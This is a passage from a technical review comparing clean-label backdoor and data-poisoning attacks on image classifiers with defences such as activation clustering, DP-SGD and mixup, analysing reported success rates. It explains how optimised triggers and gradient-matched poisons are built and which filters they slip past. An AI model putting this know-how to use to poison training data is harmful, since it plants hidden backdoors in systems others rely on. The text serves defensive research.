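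An attacker who knows what property a filter uses to identify poison can try to make poisoned examples that lack it. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data, observes that adaptive attacks have repeatedly made poisoned examples look more like clean ones while keeping them effective.

Randomness may help the defender, because an attacker who knows the defence still doesn't know its random choices. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) give each image the largest perturbation that leaves the network's prediction nearly unchanged, then add fresh random noise at every step. They argue that an attacker would have to prepare for an impossibly large number of noise patterns. But DP-SGD also draws new noise at every step, and knowing the noise level still raised the attacker's success from 1% to 40%. An attacker may only need poison that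 works on average across noise patterns.

Another option, which Geiping and colleagues proposed in 2021, is to train the network against simulated attacks. The developer creates new poisons in each batch and teaches the network to classify images correctly despite them. An adaptive gradient-matching attack succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence and in none of 20 with it. Geiping and colleagues argue that mixup is a special case of this method, because blending two images resembles an old attack that faintly overlays one image on another. If so, mixup prepares the network for a different attack from gradient matching, which may be one reason mixup protects less well.

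### Adaptive tests from 2025 and 2026

Geiping and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers tested poisoning defences against adaptive attackers less rigorously than they tested defences against attacks on finished models. Testing practice still varies. *SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that compares training examples with a small set the defender has already checked. It argues that an attacker would not know which examples are in that set, but leaves adaptive tests to future work.

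Other recent papers do include such tests, but they test their own new defences. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor attack designed to evade the defence had a success rate of 99.99% against an undefended ResNet-18. The defence reduced that rate to zero and raised clean accuracy from 88.23% to 94.49%. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) also tests its method against attackers who know it, with 5% of the data poisoned. In both papers, the people who designed the defence also designed the attack, and an independent attacker might find a weakness they missed.

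The small experiments from 2020 and 2021 are still the most direct evidence on how mixup and DP-SGD perform against adaptive gradient matching. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites Borgnia and colleagues' 2021 paper for the claim that mixup and CutMix dilute backdoor triggers.

An attacker may not need to know which defence the victim uses. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. Its attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and tries to make the poison hard to detect. The attack got past existing defences, and some of the defended models performed worse than an undefended one.

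## The three defences tested on the same backdoor attacks

Two papers give more direct evidence about backdoors than the tests on Witches' Brew, because each tested activation clustering, DP-SGD and mixup against its own clean-label backdoor attack. Souri and colleagues used Sleeper Agent (2021, revised 2022), and Lederer, Maimon and Rokach used a related attack in *Silent Killer* (2023). Both teams trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16/255, but the attack succeeded 13% of the time under DP-SGD in one paper and 91% of the time in the other.

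### How the two attacks differ

Both attacks have one source class and one target class. They use gradient matching to prepare 500 poisons from the target class, none of which contains the trigger. The victim trains from scratch, and in the main tests the attacker knows the design of the victim's network but not its starting weights.

Sleeper Agent's trigger is a colourful patch of 8 by 8 pixels, which covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker picks the patch in advance and does not optimise it, so the attack's success depends entirely on the poison. Souri and colleagues measured how much each part of their method adds to the success rate. With the patch in random positions, the attack succeeded 33.95% of the time. Choosing the images with the largest gradients as poison raised this to 63.49%. Retraining the surrogate network on the poisoned data four times, so that its gradients stayed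 close to the victim's, raised it to 85.27%.

Silent Killer's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, which the attacker optimises before making any poison. Starting from random noise, the attacker adds the pattern to many source-class images and calculates how to change each pixel value in the pattern to make a surrogate network more likely to predict the target class. The attacker moves every value a small step in that direction, limits the pattern to a change of at most 16/255 per value, and repeats. The result is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a network more likely to misclassify many different images. Such patterns can cause errors in an unpoisoned network, but they often work less well on networks other than the surrogate. The poison is meant to make the victim's network reliably sensitive to the pattern.

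Lederer and colleagues also tried an optimised patch the same size as Sleeper Agent's. The table gives attack success on three network designs with no defence. The last row shows a basic version of Sleeper Agent that they used for comparison, presumably without retraining the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent, full version | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
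| Silent Killer, whole-image pattern | 89.85% | 97.91% | 97.86% |
| Silent Killer, optimised patch | 95.92% | 41.68% | 97.35% |
| Sleeper Agent, basic version | 57.42% | 15.00% | 25.25% |

On all three designs, an optimised patch did much better than the arbitrary patch in the basic version. Silent Killer can therefore produce a strong backdoor with less effective poison than Sleeper Agent's, which matters when a defence removes or weakens some of the poison.

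The victim models' training also differed. Souri and colleagues trained for 80 passes through the data with random crops and flips, and their undefended ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of about 92%. The undefended model in Silent Killer's defence tests reached 82.64%, which is low for CIFAR-10 and suggests shorter or simpler training.

### The results side by side

| Defence | Sleeper Agent: attack success | Sleeper Agent: clean accuracy | Silent Killer: attack success | Silent Killer: clean accuracy |
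|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.16% | About 90% (inferred) | 82.64% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% | 71.28% | 73.13% |
| DP-SGD | 13.14% | 70.00% | 91.16% | 84.36% |
| Mixup | 69.75% | 91.32% | 94.24% | 81.39% |

Lederer and colleagues do not name the network they used in these tests, so the undefended success rate for Silent Killer has to be inferred. The network was most likely ResNet-18, whose clean accuracy of 83.69% elsewhere in the paper is close to the 82.64% here. The attack succeeded 90.65% of the time on that undefended ResNet-18. Compared with that rate, activation clustering lowered attack success by about 19 percentage points, and DP-SGD and mixup did not lower it. If the network was MobileNetV2 or VGG11, the undefended rate would be about 98%, and the reductions would be about 27 points for activation clustering, 7 for DP-SGD and 4 for mixup. In either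 case, activation clustering reduced attack success the most, but none of the three defences eliminated the backdoor.

Only mixup had a similar effect on accuracy in both papers, lowering it by about one point. Activation clustering lowered accuracy by 20 points in the Sleeper Agent test and 10 in the Silent Killer test. DP-SGD lowered it by 22 points in the Sleeper Agent test, but in the Silent Killer test the defended model was 1.7 points more accurate than the undefended one.

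### Why DP-SGD stopped one attack and not the other

That gain in accuracy is the best clue to why the two papers disagree. A network that loses no accuracy when trained from scratch with DP-SGD probably had very little noise added to its gradients and a loose clipping norm. Light clipping can also stabilise a training routine that was working poorly, which might explain the extra 1.7 points. Neither paper states its clipping norm, noise level or epsilon, so the accuracy figures are the only guide to how strong each defence was.

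Borgnia and colleagues' 2020 tests on Witches' Brew show that the noise level alone could produce such a gap. Raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.05 cut an unaware attacker's success from 77% to 1% and lowered the model's accuracy by about ten points. The Silent Killer run resembles the lower setting, and the Sleeper Agent run resembles a harsher version of the higher one. On this reading, the 13% and the 91% are compatible, because the first comes from strong DP-SGD and the second from very weak DP-SGD.

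The attacks may also respond differently to the same strength of defence. Sleeper Agent matches the average gradient of all 500 poisons to the attacker's goal and selects images with large gradients. Clipping each example separately shrinks the largest gradients most, which changes the average and may turn it away from that goal. Silent Killer matches each poison's gradient to the goal individually, so their sum should still point roughly towards it however much clipping shrinks each one. This difference would not matter if the victim clipped the whole batch at once, as in Borgnia and colleagues' version. Neither paper seems to include a test of it.

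DP-SGD removed most of the backdoor, and some of the remaining 13.14% may be ordinary error. A model with 70% accuracy misclassifies 30% of ordinary images. Averaged over all pairs of classes, it assigns about 3.3% of a source class to any one wrong class. The patch also hides part of the image, which probably causes more errors.

### How much of activation clustering's effect was detection

Activation clustering reduced Sleeper Agent's success by 70 points, which is surprising given how poorly it separated correctly labelled poison in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Souri and colleagues do not report how many images the filter removed or how many of those were poisoned, but the 20-point drop in accuracy implies that it discarded a lot of clean data.

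Removing some of the poisons by chance can't account for a success rate of 15%. If the filter had removed 40% of every class without regard to poison, about 300 of the 500 poisons would have remained, and Sleeper Agent succeeded 72% of the time with only 250. Even with 50 poisons, it succeeded 25% of the time.

Deletion could also have weakened the attack indirectly. The attacker computes the poison on a surrogate trained with the full dataset, and a victim trained on the filtered data will have different gradients. Sleeper Agent is sensitive to this kind of mismatch, since it scored 22 points lower without surrogate retraining. A network that has lost many images of the target class may also be less likely to predict that class.

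There is some evidence of real detection, though. In the same experiments, spectral signatures reduced attack success to 37.17% while clean accuracy fell only to 89.94%. A filter that harms accuracy so little must have weakened the attack mainly by removing poison. The poison is therefore not completely hidden among the clean images, and activation clustering may have found much of it too. But I can only guess how much of activation clustering's effect came from removing poison without a control that deletes the same number of clean images from each class and leaves the poison in place.

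Silent Killer's 71% fits either explanation. Activation clustering reduced accuracy about half as much there, so it may have removed less data. The optimised trigger also depends less on the poison, so the backdoor could still work after losing an amount of poison that would have made Sleeper Agent largely ineffective.

### A trigger that works without poison

An arbitrary patch has almost no effect on an unpoisoned network, so removing all the poison should remove almost all of the attack's success. An optimised trigger, however, can often work without any poisoning. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a BadNets patch made unpoisoned CIFAR-10 networks give the attacker's label 0.52% of the time, while an optimised perturbation did so 74.82% of the time.

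In a broader test with a bound of 8/255, Huang and colleagues made the perturbations on four different surrogate networks. These perturbations fooled an unpoisoned network 41% to 76% of the time, depending on the surrogate. After dirty-label poisoning of 1% of the training data, this rose to 82% to 97%. On average, poisoning raised the attack's success rate by only about 34 percentage points.

These perturbations are stronger than Silent Killer's in one respect, because the attacker computes a new one for every test image, whereas Silent Killer uses the same pattern for all. But Silent Killer's bound is twice as large. If its pattern fools an unpoisoned network half the time, a defence that acts only on the training data would probably not bring attack success much below 50%. A result of 71% would then look like a partial success for activation clustering instead of a near-total failure.

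### Mixup against gradient-matched backdoors

Mixup reduced accuracy the least but was also the least effective defence. It lowered Sleeper Agent's success rate by 15.5 percentage points, and Silent Killer still succeeded 94% of the time. Mixup did much better against the Turner and hidden-trigger attacks in Borgnia and colleagues' 2021 tests, but those attacks are more fragile. Both newer papers cite the original mixup, which blends two images, so their results probably don't apply to four-way mixup.

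Silent Killer's trigger may be especially likely to survive mixup. The attacker adds it to a test image as a faint layer over every pixel, and mixup trains a network to respond smoothly and proportionally to blends like this. Some of the trigger's effect also comes from features that the network learns from clean images, and mixup does not remove those features.

Neither attacker had prepared for any of the defences. One who had could probably have done better against mixup, as happened with Witches' Brew.

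### How far chance and the choice of testers matter

Souri and colleagues report each average with a margin. In a related experiment, they define the margin as the standard error over 24 runs. Each run uses a new pair of classes, and some pairs are much easier to attack than others. If the margins in the defence tests are also standard errors, each true rate plausibly lies within two margins of the reported average.

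| Defence against Sleeper Agent | Attack success | Standard error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 5.90 | 73% to 97% |
| Mixup | 69.75% | 10.77 | 48% to 91% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 5.38 | 4% to 26% |
| DP-SGD | 13.14% | 4.49 | 4% to 22% |

The ranges for mixup and no defence overlap so much that mixup may have had no effect. The two-point difference between activation clustering and DP-SGD is too small to show that one is better. But chance can't explain why both did so much better than mixup, or why DP-SGD did so much worse in the Silent Killer test.

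The mixup result also comes from fewer runs than the 24 in the related experiment. Because each success rate lies between 0% and 100%, 24 runs averaging 69.75% would have a standard error below 9.6 percentage points, however much they varied. A standard error of 10.77 is possible only with 19 runs or fewer.

In both papers, the people who designed the attack also ran the defences, so they had more reason to tune the attack carefully than to look for the settings at which a defence works best. A DP-SGD setting that ruins accuracy makes an attack look strong, and so does one that adds almost no protection. Any useful settings may lie between the two. However, three of the people behind Sleeper Agent had also co-written the 2021 paper that proposed mixup with added noise as a defence, so they had no obvious reason to want mixup to fail. The defences also had an advantage because the attackers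 did not adapt to them.

### Other defences at the same cost in accuracy

A fair way to judge a defence that lowers accuracy is to compare it with others that lower it by a similar amount. Souri and colleagues tested several more defences against the same attack. Adversarial training teaches the network to classify images correctly after small changes designed to mislead it. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that seem most involved in a backdoor, and a higher threshold removes more of them. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) assumes that the training images with the lowest loss early in training are poisoned, sets them aside, and then trains the network to unlearn them.

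| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 91.32% | 69.75% |
| Spectral signatures | 89.94% | 37.17% |
| Adversarial training | 88.63% | 52.83% |
| ABL, 15 passes of unlearning | 82.34% | 64.11% |
| ANP, threshold 0.05 | 80.05% | 51.03% |
| Activation clustering | 72.38% | 15.17% |
| ANP, threshold 0.10 | 71.75% | 27.87% |
| DP-SGD | 70.00% | 13.14% |
| ABL, 20 passes of unlearning | 64.55% | 59.51% |
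| ANP, threshold 0.15 | 50.47% | 17.77% |

Low accuracy does not remove a backdoor by itself. The model with 20 passes of unlearning was less accurate than the DP-SGD model, but the trigger still worked about 60% of the time. Activation clustering and DP-SGD also did better than ANP at similar accuracy, although the difference could be due to chance. These results are reasonable evidence that both defences acted on the backdoor specifically and did not just make the classifier worse. A comparison with an undefended model of equal accuracy would be stronger evidence, because unlearning and pruning damage a network differently from noisy training.

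Few developers would accept a 20-point loss of accuracy, and Souri and colleagues call such defences unattractive for that reason. Spectral signatures offered the best compromise in the table, cutting the attack's success by more than half while lowering accuracy by about two points. But that result also has a wide margin of error, and the same filter did badly on other clean-label attacks.

### Narcissus and later clean-label attacks

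The 2022 version of Narcissus does not test activation clustering, mixup or DP-SGD. Zeng and colleagues tried five other defences, mostly on CIFAR-10 models trained with 25 poisoned images. That is 0.05% of the training set, a twentieth of the budget in the tests above. At test time, the attacker makes the trigger three times as strong as in the training images. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 97.10% of the time, and the model's clean accuracy was 95.34%.

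Two of the defences look for backdoors in a finished model or try to prune them away:

- Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. It flagged no class. The method assumes that a trigger occupies a small area, whereas this one covers the whole image. It also failed to flag the backdoored class in any of Souri and colleagues' experiments, even though Sleeper Agent's trigger is a patch.
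- Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the model briefly on clean data. In the best case, attack success fell only to 90.8%. The trigger resembles the target class, so it probably activates neurons that the model needs for ordinary images.

A third defence, I-BAU, repeatedly constructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. It weakened the backdoor more than the other two, but its results fluctuated even after 100 rounds, and it began to remove genuine features of the classes before the backdoor was gone.

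ABL fared worst, with attack success still at 98.47% after unlearning and clean accuracy down to 83.27%. Of the 500 images ABL set aside as suspicious, only three came from the target class, and none of those was poisoned. When Zeng and colleagues used ten times as much poison, ABL set aside ten images from the target class, three of them poisoned. Sorting by loss failed because the poisoned images had no lower loss than many clean ones.

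The fifth defence, a detector that looks for fine-grained patterns, identified every image with the original trigger. When Zeng and colleagues restricted the trigger to smooth patterns, the detection rate fell to 58.96%. The smoother trigger was less efficient and needed 0.8% of the training set to be poisoned to succeed 90.30% of the time.

These results suggest that activation clustering would probably miss the poisons, that mixup would dilute a whole-image pattern without breaking its link to the label, and that DP-SGD has the best chance of working. Twenty-five poisons are 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 class, and k-means would isolate them only if they were about seven times as far from the clean images as the two halves of an even split are from each other. DP-SGD limits each example's influence separately, and 25 examples have little influence combined. But it could not stop the network from learning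 the target class's real features, which the trigger imitates.

More recent attack papers have tested other defences. Huang and colleagues tested their attack against STRIP, spectral signatures, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and two methods of repairing a trained model. In their main tests, on the dirty-label version of the attack, spectral signatures gave poisoned and clean images similar scores, and pruning reduced accuracy and attack success together. The clean-label version poisoned 10% of the training set and succeeded 92.22% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 24.01% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

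Xiang and colleagues hid their attack's trigger in AI-generated training images and tested it against Neural Cleanse and DataElixir, which uses an image generator to clean the training images. Neural Cleanse detected nothing. DataElixir reduced attack success from 98.27% to 78.28% on a small version of CIFAR-10, and from 72.44% to 51.20% on ten classes of ImageNet. The attack also worked on a small vision transformer, a newer type of network than those in the older tests, with success ranging from 50.00% on the ImageNet classes to 98.19% on faces.

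In the same experiments, the older attacks did badly on CIFAR-10 when there were only 100 original images per class and no generated ones. Sleeper Agent succeeded 10.41% of the time and Narcissus 6.93%, although Narcissus still reached 73.20% on faces. A developer who tested any defence against Sleeper Agent on such a small dataset would see a low attack success rate even if the defence did nothing.
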